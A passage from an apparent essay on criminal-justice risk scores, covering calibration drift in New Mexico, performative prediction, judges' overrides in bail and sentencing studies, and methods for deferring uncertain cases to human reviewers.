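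In Bernalillo County, the AUC for missed court was 0.66 for both groups, so the nine facts alone are unlikely to explain the problem in South Dakota. It may come from local courts, distances, or the sample, which the researchers wanted to replace with a more representative one. The national reviews alone would have given a county no reason to expect this problem.

Labels such as "poor" and "good" aren't consistent from one study to the next either. Severson and Ferguson call an AUC of 0.64 to 0.71 "good", while Severson calls nearly the same range "fair" in a later statewide study, though both studies cite the same 2013 benchmarks.

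### What extra hearings did in Bernalillo County

The clearest published case of drift over time also comes from Bernalillo County. Severson and Ferguson studied 22,387 felony cases from July 2017 to June 2023 in which the court had released the defendant. Among cases opened before mid-March 2020, 19.7% of defendants missed court, compared with 29.7% among cases opened between then and early May 2023. The rate of new arrests did not change significantly.

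In March 2022 the New Mexico Supreme Court ordered status hearings (short check-ins before a judge) for defendants who were not in custody. The researchers counted 21 status hearings between 2017 and 2021 and 2,492 in 2022 and 2023. They think the new hearings are probably the main cause of the increase, so defendants had not necessarily become less reliable. But the later period also includes two pandemic years before the order, so the hearings may not explain all of the increase.

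When cases have more hearings, more defendants miss at least one, even if their behavior doesn't change. If a defendant has a 7% chance of missing any one hearing, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%, over three hearings, and 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%, over five. The 7% is made up, and the calculation assumes that hearings are independent, but it shows that two extra hearings could produce a jump as large as Bernalillo County's.

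This jump did not show up in the AUC, which was 0.66 for all six years, compared with 0.64 in an earlier study of cases up to March 2020. The county also pools the whole period when it reports court appearance by score. About 11% of people with a score of 1 missed court, and about 45% of people with a score of 6. Those averages are probably too high for 2018 and too low for 2023.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that researchers can trust studies of missed court more than studies of rearrest, because the number of police on the street doesn't affect who misses a hearing. That is true, but the court's calendar does affect it. In Bernalillo County, the missed-court rate rose by half while the rearrest rate held steady. The new hearings may also raise future scores. If staff count a missed status hearing like any other, people arrested in later years will have more missed hearings on their records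 than people with the same habits had in 2018.

### Old data after bail reform

Logan Koepke and David Robinson made the best-known argument about outdated data in "Danger Ahead", a 2018 law review article. Bail reformers introduce reminders, help with transport and other support so that more people return to court without having to post bail. Developers trained most tools on records from before those changes, so the tools will overstate the risk of releasing people now. Koepke and Robinson call the results "zombie predictions" and worry that they will undermine the reforms by making release look more dangerous than it is. They want any jurisdiction that uses a tool to keep updating it with data from after the reform.

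The PSA is an example, because its developers fitted its weights to cases from before its 2013 launch. But Koepke and Robinson's claim that old data mislead is better supported than their claim about the direction of the error. Bernalillo County's new hearings raised the rate of missed court appearances, so older data would have understated it. Reform also changes who is released. If judges start to release people they would once have detained, and had good reasons to detain some of them that no database records, the newly released people will do worse than their scores suggest.

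How much harm an outdated score does depends on how an agency uses it. If a county gives the 200 places in a supervision program to the 200 people with the highest scores, it needs only the ranking, which reminders hardly change. A cutoff also depends on how much risk each score represents. Louisiana bars prisoners from a parole hearing if their TIGER rating is moderate or high. If better drug treatment halved parole violations at every rating, prisoners rated moderate might become as safe as those rated low used to be, but the law would still bar them from a hearing.

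### When decisions change the outcomes they predict

A score can also change outcomes, because officials act on it. In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that an agency's earlier decisions affect the outcomes in its records. If a model ignores this, its predictions will reflect how people fared under the old treatment but will be presented as holding under any treatment.

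Suppose that 50% of people with a certain record would miss court without supervision, and 30% would miss it with regular check-ins. The county orders check-ins only for people whose predicted risk is above 40%. In the first year the model's prediction is 50%, so the county orders check-ins, and 30% miss court. Analysts retrain the model on that year's data, and its prediction falls to 30%. The county then stops the check-ins, and 50% miss court. Retraining raises the prediction to 50% again, and the cycle repeats. No prediction for this group can be accurate, because a prediction above 40% leads to a rate of 30%, and any other prediction leads to a rate of 50%.

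If the county responds more gradually, the predictions can settle with retraining. For example, if supervision increases with the prediction p so that the share who miss court is 0.5 − 0.4p, then starting from 50%, successive rounds of retraining give 30%, 38% and about 35%. The numbers approach 35.7%, where the prediction matches the outcome. Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020), who named this problem performative prediction, proved more generally that, under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining converges if outcomes respond only mildly to changes in the model. But a judge who read 35.7% as this group's risk without supervision would underestimate it by about 14 percentage points.

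Raji and colleagues recommend estimating a separate outcome for each decision. In their notation, Y(1) is what would happen to a person with check-ins and Y(0) is what would happen without them. A tool would estimate the average of each outcome for people with facts x, written E[Y(1) | x] and E[Y(0) | x], and the difference would show whom check-ins help. But each person either gets check-ins or doesn't, so someone has to find similar people who were treated differently for reasons unrelated to their risk.

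Bernalillo County's records show how hard this is without such a comparison. Among people with a failure-to-appear score of 4, between 29% and 31% missed court at every recommended level of supervision, from the lightest check-ins to the strictest conditions. Judges departed from the recommendations in some cases. Supervision may have made no difference, or it may have offset a higher risk of missing court among people with stricter recommendations, who also had higher new-arrest scores. An analyst who retrained the score on these records could not tell which explanation was right.

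A decision based on a prediction can also make that prediction come true. A parole officer who sees a high score may visit and test for alcohol more often, and so catch violations that would go unnoticed in someone else. Calvin Alexander lost his chance of a parole hearing in Louisiana partly because of a violation for drinking and staying out late. The next version of a tool built on such records would count violations found through closer supervision as evidence of greater danger, and it would still appear well calibrated.

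### Equally good models that disagree on new cases

Developers usually choose a model by testing it on past cases held back from training, but that test may not be enough to pick one. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained the same kinds of models repeatedly, changing little more than the random numbers that start the training. The resulting models did equally well on the held-back data but differed on harder tests, for example when models that detect eye disease had to read images from a type of camera absent from their training. The researchers called this underspecification, meaning that the data and the test can't distinguish between many models that behave differently once conditions change.

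For example, suppose that in one county almost everyone with a prior conviction has missed a hearing, and almost no one else has. One model starts everyone at 10% and adds 20 points for a conviction. Another starts everyone at 10% and adds 20 points for a missed hearing. Their predictions agree for nearly everyone in the county's files, so no one can tell from those files which model is right. The county next door has sent reminders for years, and many people there have a conviction but have never missed a hearing. The first model gives each of them 30%, and the second gives 10%.

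Dawes's finding about simple sums has a drawback. When facts go together and their weights hardly matter, past data may not reveal the right weights. The choice of weights begins to matter once the facts stop going together.

New Mexico may offer a real example of facts whose predictive value changes from place to place. In Bernalillo County, Severson and Ferguson used a random forest to rank the PSA's facts by how much each helped predict missed court, and a hearing missed in the past two years ranked first. Severson and colleagues did much the same in the First and Thirteenth Districts, where a hearing missed more than two years ago ranked first and a recent one ranked near the bottom. For predicting new arrests, age was among the least useful facts in Bernalillo County and the most useful in the other two districts. The facts may really predict differently in these places, or the models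 may be dividing credit arbitrarily among overlapping facts, as tied models would. The PSA gives recent missed hearings more points than older ones everywhere.

Later researchers have counted how many people such ties affect. In data on the COMPAS tool, Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun (2020) found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave conflicting predictions for more than 17% of people. Similarly, Lee and colleagues' two admissions scores were equally accurate but differed for most applicants.

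A short, published points table avoids some of this. It gives everyone with the same record the same score, whatever random numbers a computer drew, and anyone can see its weights. But publishing the weights doesn't show that they are right for another county.

### Keeping a score up to date

The usual reply is that agencies should test a score locally before they rely on it. Raji and colleagues describe a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had a reported AUC above 0.80. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis and raised too many false alarms.

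Courts seem to test pretrial risk assessment tools less often than they should. The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies recommends a new validation every two or three years, but jurisdictions rarely validate the tools locally, according to *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*. That undated page from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit critical of these tools, gives no figures.

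Small counties may be unable to comply. To estimate a rate near 30% to within five percentage points, a county needs about 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.05², or 323, released defendants with finished cases. The PSA has six levels, so estimating a local rate for each would take nearly 2,000 defendants. When researchers collected New Mexico's data, Los Alamos County had scored 74 defendants. Such a county can pool its cases with its neighbors', but neighbors can differ a lot, as the state's First and Thirteenth Districts do.

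Large places can lack usable data too. The statewide New Mexico study could use only 10,872 of its 53,268 cases. Release logs were missing for at least 40.5% of cases, and many of the existing logs were handwritten or badly scanned, so the researchers' software couldn't read them. A current language model could probably read most of the scans, but it couldn't supply the missing logs. Race was unknown for nearly two-thirds of the people in the final sample, so the researchers could not check whether the score worked equally well across racial groups.

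Continuous monitoring needs less data than a full validation. To check only whether something has changed, a court can track its overall rate of missed hearings each month. With 200 recent cases, the estimate would be accurate to about six percentage points, which is enough to detect a rise from 20% to 30%. A clerk in Bernalillo County could have spotted the problem soon after the extra hearings began, well before the validation report came out in July 2024.

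When an agency knows that rates have changed, the easiest fix is to recalibrate the tool, which means keeping the weights and adjusting the probabilities. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* recalibrated OxRec, a violence risk tool developed in Sweden, using records of 9,072 prisoners and 6,329 people on probation in the Netherlands. The researchers assumed that each fact mattered as much in one country as in the other, and the adjusted tool performed somewhat better. They also had to find Dutch substitutes for some Swedish facts, such as replacing a history of alcohol use disorder with a note that the person was "drinking a lot". The two applied to similar shares of prisoners, 21% and 22%, which is encouraging, but a heavy drinker and a person with a diagnosis may carry different risks.

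Recalibration can't correct a wrong weight. Developers have to retrain the tool to do that, and local officials may not have permission. The PSA adds two points to the new-arrest total of anyone aged 22 or younger. In Bernalillo County, this age factor had almost no correlation with new arrests (−0.016), and Severson and Ferguson suggest that it may need rescoring for the local population. The PSA's ban on local changes to the points stops officials from adjusting the weights until they like the results, and it lets researchers compare places. But it also means that a county can pay for a validation, learn that a factor doesn't work there, and be unable to fix it without choosing another tool.

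Retraining has drawbacks even where an agency is free to do it. Outcomes arrive slowly. In the New Mexico districts, an average of 114 days passed between a defendant's release and the end of the case. Fresh data are scarce at first, so developers must choose between many old cases that may mislead and a few new ones that give noisy estimates. Retraining on records shaped by the old score can set off the cycles described above. Two people with identical records may also get different scores because one came to court after an update, which is awkward for a tool promoted mainly for its consistency.

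Judges have no obvious advantage here, because their experience goes out of date too. A judge who spent 20 years on the bench before text reminders began formed her impressions without them. She can adjust faster than a points table, because she can lower her estimates the day she hears that the texts have started. But she won't know how much to lower them, and she probably won't find out whether she guessed right. In Bernalillo County in 2022, a judge who noticed more absences could easily have concluded that defendants had become less trustworthy, when many of them had more hearings to miss.

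## Whether judges' overrides correct the score's errors

A judge who knows that a score is out of date or lacks an important fact can override it, and judges do so often. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city departed from 18% of a risk tool's recommendations between 2016 and 2020. The judges released 54% of the people whom the tool recommended detaining and detained 12% of those whom it recommended releasing. Overrides are common enough that they could either correct or add many errors.

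How often judges agree with a score can also mislead. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge saw the PSA's report in only a random half of the cases. The PSA there came with a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which frees a defendant on a signed promise to return. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, and its counts give these percentages.

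| | Report withheld | Report shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge made the recommended decision 70% of the time without seeing the recommendations. The report raised that rate by only about 5.6 percentage points. It barely changed the overall use of cash bail, so its main effect was to change slightly who had to pay. With the report, the judge departed from about a quarter of the recommendations and was more lenient than recommended in 70% of those cases.

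The evidence on judges therefore shows frequent overrides more than blind deference. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise describe the tools' effects on bail and sentencing decisions as modest at most. Judges don't ignore recommendations altogether, though. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

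### Comparing judges with a score at the same release rate

A judge may override a score because she thinks it is wrong about a defendant, or because she accepts more or less risk than the tool's designers. Only the first kind of override can show whether she predicts better than the score. Angelova and colleagues separate these two reasons by comparing each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate.

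Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16% of those 80 miss court or get arrested again, which the researchers call misconduct. The researchers ask what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80 people with the lowest scores. A judge who differs from the designers only in how much risk she accepts would rank defendants as the score does, so she would release the same 80 people and get the same result. If the results differ, she must be ranking defendants differently. The measure for each judge is:

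effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − score's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A positive number means that the judge does worse than the score. The number is hard to calculate because the judge detained some of the 80 people whom the score would have released, and we can't observe what they would have done if released (the selective labels problem).

The researchers avoid this problem by using the court's schedule, as the New York study did. About 60 judges rotate through day and night shifts, so which judge a defendant sees is close to random among people arrested at the same time and place.

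Suppose one judge releases 80% of people whose score is at or below some cutoff, and 11% of those released commit misconduct. Another judge releases 90% of such people, and the misconduct rate is 12%. A straight line through these two points reaches 13% at a release rate of 100%, which is an estimate of the misconduct rate if everyone in the group were released, including the people whom one judge or the other detained. The researchers drew such lines through the results of all 62 judges in the study. For everyone whom the tool recommended releasing, the line reached 13.8%.

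They then repeated this at several cutoffs and joined the estimates into a curve that gives the score's misconduct rate at every release rate. A judge whose result lies above the curve did worse than the score. Because some judges had few cases, they finally adjusted the count of such judges for chance.

Extending the line is the method's weakest point, because nobody knows whether the pattern among judges would continue all the way to 100%. But many judges released a high share of low-scoring defendants, so the lines often had little distance left to cover. Allowing the line to bend lowered the 13.8% estimate to 12.8%, which would make the judges look worse. The near-random assignment matters a great deal, because simply assuming the best and then the worst about everyone in detention would have put the share of judges who did worse than the score anywhere from 0% to 98%.

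### Most judges did worse, and some did better

About 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and the other 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the version of their paper that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025. At the judges' existing release rates, their discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues also found that 69% of the judges did worse than a rule that released the same number of people at random. The margin of error runs from roughly 42% to 97%, so it is likely, but not certain, that most judges were no better than chance.

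Among the people the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, while the researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. The people they detained were therefore safer, on average, than the people they let go. Detention still reduced total misconduct, because the judges released only 83% of defendants. About 13 of every 100 defendants committed misconduct, compared with an estimated rate of nearly 15 if all had been released.

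The results barely depended on which kind of misconduct the researchers counted. When they weighted each kind by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the score. A more sophisticated machine-learned model outperformed the city's tool, and 95% of judges did worse than that model.

However, the judges in this court had little chance to learn anything useful from defendants. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing started. Defendants appeared by video from the jail, the hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judges rarely asked questions. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders said little. By the time Tom Weller could have explained his hospital stay, the judge would already have decided. The magistrates in Harris County, by contrast, heard from both sides. The study is therefore strong evidence against overrides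 based on a quick reading of a report, but weaker evidence against overrides by a judge who listens to the defendant.

### What the better judges did differently

In this city, the better judges overrode the score about as often as the others, at the same points on the scale and for people with similar records. They differed in whose scores they overrode. This goes against the simplest lesson of the break-even calculation, that reviewers should override less.

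To find out what guided those choices, the researchers trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded data. In New York, a model of this kind did better than the judges as a whole. Here the better judges outperformed the model that predicted their decisions, which suggests that they learned something useful from the rest of the report. The other judges did worse than the model that predicted theirs, so their use of the extra information made their decisions worse.

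The report contained several facts that the score did not use, such as the defendant's address, a description of the charge and warnings from pretrial officers. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. The officers' warnings, for example that a defendant was a threat to others, did predict misconduct, but the weaker judges paid less attention to them than the better judges did.

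For these comparisons, the researchers counted a judge as weaker only if there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse than the score. The better group therefore includes some judges who probably did slightly worse. On average, though, its misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the score's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points above. Judges' results were also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between the first and second halves of their cases.

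The weaker judges also overreacted to shocking events. After hearing the case of someone accused of committing a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release, judges cut their release rates by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, then returned to normal. Such a case gives almost no evidence about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had made the original decision to release. The fall was 5.6 points among the weaker judges, while the better judges showed none. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. The people released after such an event did not behave noticeably better, though they should have if the judges had become better at spotting risk.

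The event feels decisive because it is rare and vivid, but unlike the broken leg in Meehl's example, it has no connection with the person in front of the judge.

Part of the better judges' advantage may have come from something other than prediction. They were about 9 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while the weaker judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail. If treatment keeps some people out of trouble, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better at telling who is dangerous. The comparison treats every decision as either release or detention, so it can't separate the effect of conditions from the effect of better prediction. Defendants and the public benefit either way, but a court that wanted to copy the better judges would need to know whether their advantage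 came from whom they released or from the conditions they set.

These judges would also be hard to identify in advance. Experience, a law degree and political affiliation did not predict who did better. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that estimate is imprecise. It could also be a coincidence, because police experience was the only one of several traits to show a clear relationship. A court would have to keep a record of each judge's results, as Meehl recommended.

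### The trial in Wisconsin

The mid-Atlantic study compares judges who could see a score with the score itself, so it cannot show what the same judges would have done without one. The Dane County trial can show this, and its random assignment also solves part of the selective labels problem without extrapolation.

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants without a report and 100 with one, assigned at random, and grants 75 signature bonds in each group. Without the report, 15 of the 75 people get into trouble and 60 don't. With the report, 12 get into trouble and 63 don't. Nobody knows how many of the people required to post cash would have behaved well. But because the defendants were randomly assigned, each group of 100 contains about the same total number, N, who would behave well on a signature bond. The judge therefore required cash needlessly from N − 60 people without the report and N −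 63 with it. The report prevented three needless cash bail decisions and three bad releases, whatever N is.

In the actual trial, the report made no significant difference to the judge's errors, whether the researchers counted missed hearings, new arrests or new violent arrests. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, also found little overall effect. It did find hints that the report made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men with high scores.

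The researchers then asked how the PSA would have done if the judge had always followed it. No group in the trial was handled that way, and when the judge required cash from someone for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond, the researchers couldn't know how that person would have behaved on a signature alone. They could only calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data. They still established that the PSA alone would have led to more needless cash bail, especially for non-white arrestees, but the data did not show that it would have prevented more bad releases.

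For new arrests, Ben-Michael and colleagues could show that the judge did better than the PSA alone if a needless cash bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in an arrest. At lower ratios the result was uncertain. They tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and could not show that the PSA was better at any of them.

They also searched for the best rule for when to show the judge the PSA. The best rule showed it only when the scores for missed court and new arrest were fairly high and the violence flag was present, but this would have reduced errors by only about one percentage point. When they gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, Meta's open language model, its decisions were also harsher than the judge's. Newer models might do better, and Llama 3 was given only those inputs, not a full case file.

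These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and they come from one county.

### How a score can beat a judge and still give worse advice

The score did better than most judges in one city but worse than the judge in Dane County. Much of the difference comes from what each study compared. Angelova and colleagues tested whether the score ranked people better than the judges did, holding the number of releases equal. The Wisconsin researchers tested the PSA's actual recommendations, which were for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%.

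The same score can pass the first test and fail the second. In an invented example, 20 of 100 defendants would miss court if released on a signature. An error is either setting cash bail for someone who would have appeared or giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court.

| | Given cash bail | Needless cash bail | Missed court after signature bond | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
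| Judge | 20 | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Score, same number given cash bail | 20 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Score, at its own stricter cutoff | 40 | 28 | 8 | 36 |

The score ranks people better than the judge does, so it makes fewer errors when each picks 20 people. But the county has set the cutoff so that 40 people must post cash, and the extra needless cash bail outweighs the missed hearings this cutoff prevents. If a missed hearing were three times as bad as needless cash bail, the judge's weighted errors would total 56 and the strict cutoff's 52, so the recommendations would be better than the judge's decisions.

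The cutoff matters even more when the event is rare. About 5% of the people in the Dane County trial were arrested for a new violent crime. If that is close to the share who would have been arrested on signature bonds, a rule that requires cash from 36% of defendants must require it needlessly from at least 31%. A judge who requires it from 25% is bound to be wrong less often, even with no insight.

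The tools also differed. The mid-Atlantic city built its own tool, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times, while Dane County used the PSA's national points. Dane County turned those points into recommendations with the kind of framework that Arnold Ventures dropped in 2018, so the trial provides little evidence on whether the newer grids help.

The evidence against judges' overrides is therefore mostly about whom they detain. It doesn't show that a court should adopt whatever cutoff came with the tool.

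### When a departure isn't a mistake

Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city may consider only the risk of misconduct, so the researchers could fairly measure their decisions against that risk. Angelova and colleagues note that the effect of discretion is hard to measure in sentencing because sentencing has several aims.

Virginia introduced risk scores for felony sentencing partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent offenses out of prison. In "Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans" (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac report that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

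One reason was that judges consistently gave young defendants lighter sentences than their scores suggested. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they regard young people as less responsible for what they do. Suppose a 20-year-old has a 40% chance of reoffending and a 45-year-old who committed the same offense has a 20% chance. A judge who gives the 20-year-old the shorter sentence would be making a mistake if the only aim were to prevent crime. But she may know the risk and accept it because she thinks he deserves less punishment.

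Stevenson and Doleac conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how often judges predict badly, since some of what looked like error was a difference in aims. That difference also limits what a score can achieve, because if judges won't hold youth against a defendant, much of the benefit of including age, one of the score's strongest predictors, is lost.

This explanation probably accounts for less of the result in the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis within groups defined by defendants' race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge. If judges had been trading accuracy for leniency toward one of these groups, they should have done about as well as the score within each group, but at least 74% of judges still did worse. More accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release, so the less accurate judges weren't giving up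 accuracy for racial fairness. Judges could still favor defendants for reasons the researchers didn't test, such as having a sick relative to care for. The law there doesn't allow that, but many people would not call it an error.

### Who gets the blame

Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to how well it predicts. Researchers had an unusual chance to study this in Kentucky, because judges there could already hear a defendant's risk level before the state began recommending how to act on it.

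In 2011, pretrial officers described cases to judges by telephone and often mentioned whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. That June, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. Judges who disagreed could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk."

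Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared changes in decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with those for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. Decisions not to require money rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of this increase could have come from judges who had never asked about the risk level and now had to consider it, but Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone raised these decisions by 30 to 40% for defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk.

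Albright explains this with a simple model of a judge who worries about blame. The judge requires money if

chance of detention × cost of detaining < chance of misconduct × cost of a release that goes wrong

Suppose that a money requirement would leave a defendant in jail half the time, and the judge counts that as a loss of 2, so the expected loss from requiring money is 1. The chance of misconduct after release is 20%, and the judge counts a release that goes wrong as a loss of 6, so the expected loss from release is 1.2. The judge requires money. Then the legislature recommends release. If the defendant commits a crime, the judge can now say that the decision followed state policy, so the loss from a bad release falls to 4. The expected loss from release falls to 0.8, and the judge releases the defendant, though the estimated risk is still 20%.

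The result fits this model, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from a statute and they thought the legislature was entitled to set the policy. Under either explanation, judges can change their decisions without coming to a different view of the defendant.

Fear of blame can also push judges toward detention. Albright describes how the Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal after a defendant given low bail against the risk assessment went on to kill. Judges take a visible risk when they release someone against a recommendation and almost none when they detain someone against one, because a person in jail can't show that release would have been safe. This may partly explain why judges in Santa Cruz County overrode recommendations to release so much more often than recommendations to detain, though Dane County's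 judge leaned toward leniency.

Even in Kentucky, judges overrode many recommendations. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but before the law judges had let only 32% of all defendants go without a money requirement. A 50% rise would bring that share to about 48%, which would still leave roughly half of the recommendations unheeded. In a 2018 article on the same law, Stevenson found that it only slightly increased the number of people released from jail, and that judges gradually returned toward their old habits. Missed hearings and new crimes before trial also rose. So the recommendations had a large effect on the kind of bail judges set but a much smaller one on who stayed in jail.

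### Why judges ignore scores

Interviews suggest that many judges don't strongly object to a score but simply find it unhelpful. For "Ghosting the Machine" (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new risk tool for sentencing. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and some called it useless or a waste of time. Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms doesn't explain this. Counties had their own customs for the reports judges read before sentencing, and the tool fitted badly with some of them. The state's sentencing commission had also weakened the tool after years of criticism and had done a poor job of telling judges about it.

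A judge may also agree with a score and have no way to act on it. John Monahan, Anne Metz and Brandon Garrett surveyed Virginia's judges for a paper published in 2018. A strong majority thought sentences for offenders covered by the state's tool should take account of the risk of reoffending, but a strong majority also said the alternatives to prison in their area were inadequate at best. A low score gives a judge little reason to choose drug treatment over prison if the nearest program is full. Most also opposed a requirement to explain in writing why they had not chosen an alternative for a low-risk offender.

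Written reasons would make overrides easier to study. Kentucky's two-word explanations can't show whether a judge had information that the score left out, and neither can a court record that lists only the final decision. Riley found in interviews that pretrial officers sometimes change a score or its recommendation before the judge sees it, which makes overrides even harder to study. In the mid-Atlantic city, officers recommended an override in about 8% of cases, almost always toward detention. A judge who then detained the defendant was overriding the score but agreeing with the officer, and researchers would need a record of both recommendations to tell whether the score or the officer was right.

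## Whether a tool can tell which cases to hand to a person

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study did worse than the score because they overrode it for the wrong people. Some computer scientists would let the tool choose which cases go to a person. It would decide the ordinary ones and pass on the rest, so the person would have more time for each and could not wrongly override the others. Australia's disability law works roughly like this, but officials there have to specify themselves which claims a program may decide. Researchers have several ways to work out that division from data.

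### Passing on uncertain cases

The simplest method uses the tool's own probabilities. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should decline to answer. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1 and a human review costs r. A tool that estimates a probability p of a missed hearing, and acts on the likelier outcome, will be wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. It should pass the case on if

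min(p, 1 − p) > r

If an error is five times as bad as a review, the tool would send a judge everyone whose estimated chance of missing court is between 20% and 80%. At New Mexico's rates, that includes Tom Weller, at 37%, but not someone with a score of 2, at 17%. No PSA score would reach 80%, because even at the top score in Bernalillo County only about 45% of people missed court. So the tool would automatically release the people least likely to miss court and leave everyone else to the judge.

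Chow's rule assumes that a review is worth its cost. Weller's 37% may reflect something a judge could find out, or luck that nobody can foresee. If it reflects luck, the court pays for a review that doesn't improve the decision.

A tool that declines to answer can also change what people decide. Researchers usually estimate the benefit of abstention by simulation, assuming that people who get no prediction decide as if the tool didn't exist. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. They read descriptions of real patients who were struggling to breathe and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Some saw all of the tool's predictions. Others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely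 to mislead them. The results below cover only the predictions that were likely to mislead.

| | Correct decisions | Patients left untreated who needed treatment | Patients treated needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Misleading predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Misleading predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped needless treatment, but clinicians still failed to treat some patients who needed it. Every clinician in the last group had ticked a box to confirm that a withheld prediction was not evidence about the patient's condition. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some still took it as a sign that the condition was absent. A benefits officer who sees "no recommendation" could make the same mistake.

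The experiment also tested abstention under more favorable conditions than a working tool would have. The researchers used the correct diagnoses, which no working tool has, to choose which predictions to withhold, so about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. Practice with such tools may help, though. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one and by 2 points among those who had, but the researchers did not test that difference, and the two groups also differed in age and training.

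### Learning to defer

A method called learning to defer drops the assumption that people get the hard cases right. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) with training a predictor and a referral rule together, and Madras and colleagues (2018) with adding the human expert's own decisions to the calculation. For each kind of record, the system compares two error rates and refers the case if

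person's error rate + cost of the review < tool's error rate

Here is an invented court with two kinds of record.

| | Cases | Tool's errors | Judge's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain records | 1,000 | 100 | 180 |
| Mixed records | 200 | 70 | 50 |

The tool alone makes 170 errors and the judge alone makes 230. If the judge decides only the mixed records and the tool decides the rest, the total is 150. The judge is less accurate than the tool overall, but she still improves the result, avoiding one error for every ten records she reviews. This is a good answer to the complaint that agencies ask people to check a tool that predicts better than they do.

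The numbers in the table are hard to get. Developers have to know how well the judge would have decided similar cases without the tool, but courts learn outcomes only for people they release. A judge who used to see every case may also do better or worse when seeing only the hard ones.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) explains that systems that refer cases to people usually learn from a fixed set of past cases with known answers. The paper studies a system that learns while in use, from the answers people give on the cases it refers. Those answers arrive late, and the system gets none for the cases it decides itself. In a benefits office, the system would therefore learn nothing from a wrongful automatic refusal unless the claimant complained and somebody recorded the result.

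### Conformal prediction

Neither method guarantees how often the tool will be right. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, does offer a guarantee, though a narrower one than it seems. The tool gives a set of possible outcomes for each case. If the set contains one outcome, the tool can decide, and if it contains more, the case goes to a person.

Developers hold back n past cases and give each a strangeness value, which is 1 minus the probability the tool had assigned to what actually happened. They sort these values from low to high and take as the cutoff the one in position

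k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where α is the error rate they will accept. A new defendant's set includes every outcome whose strangeness is no higher than the cutoff.

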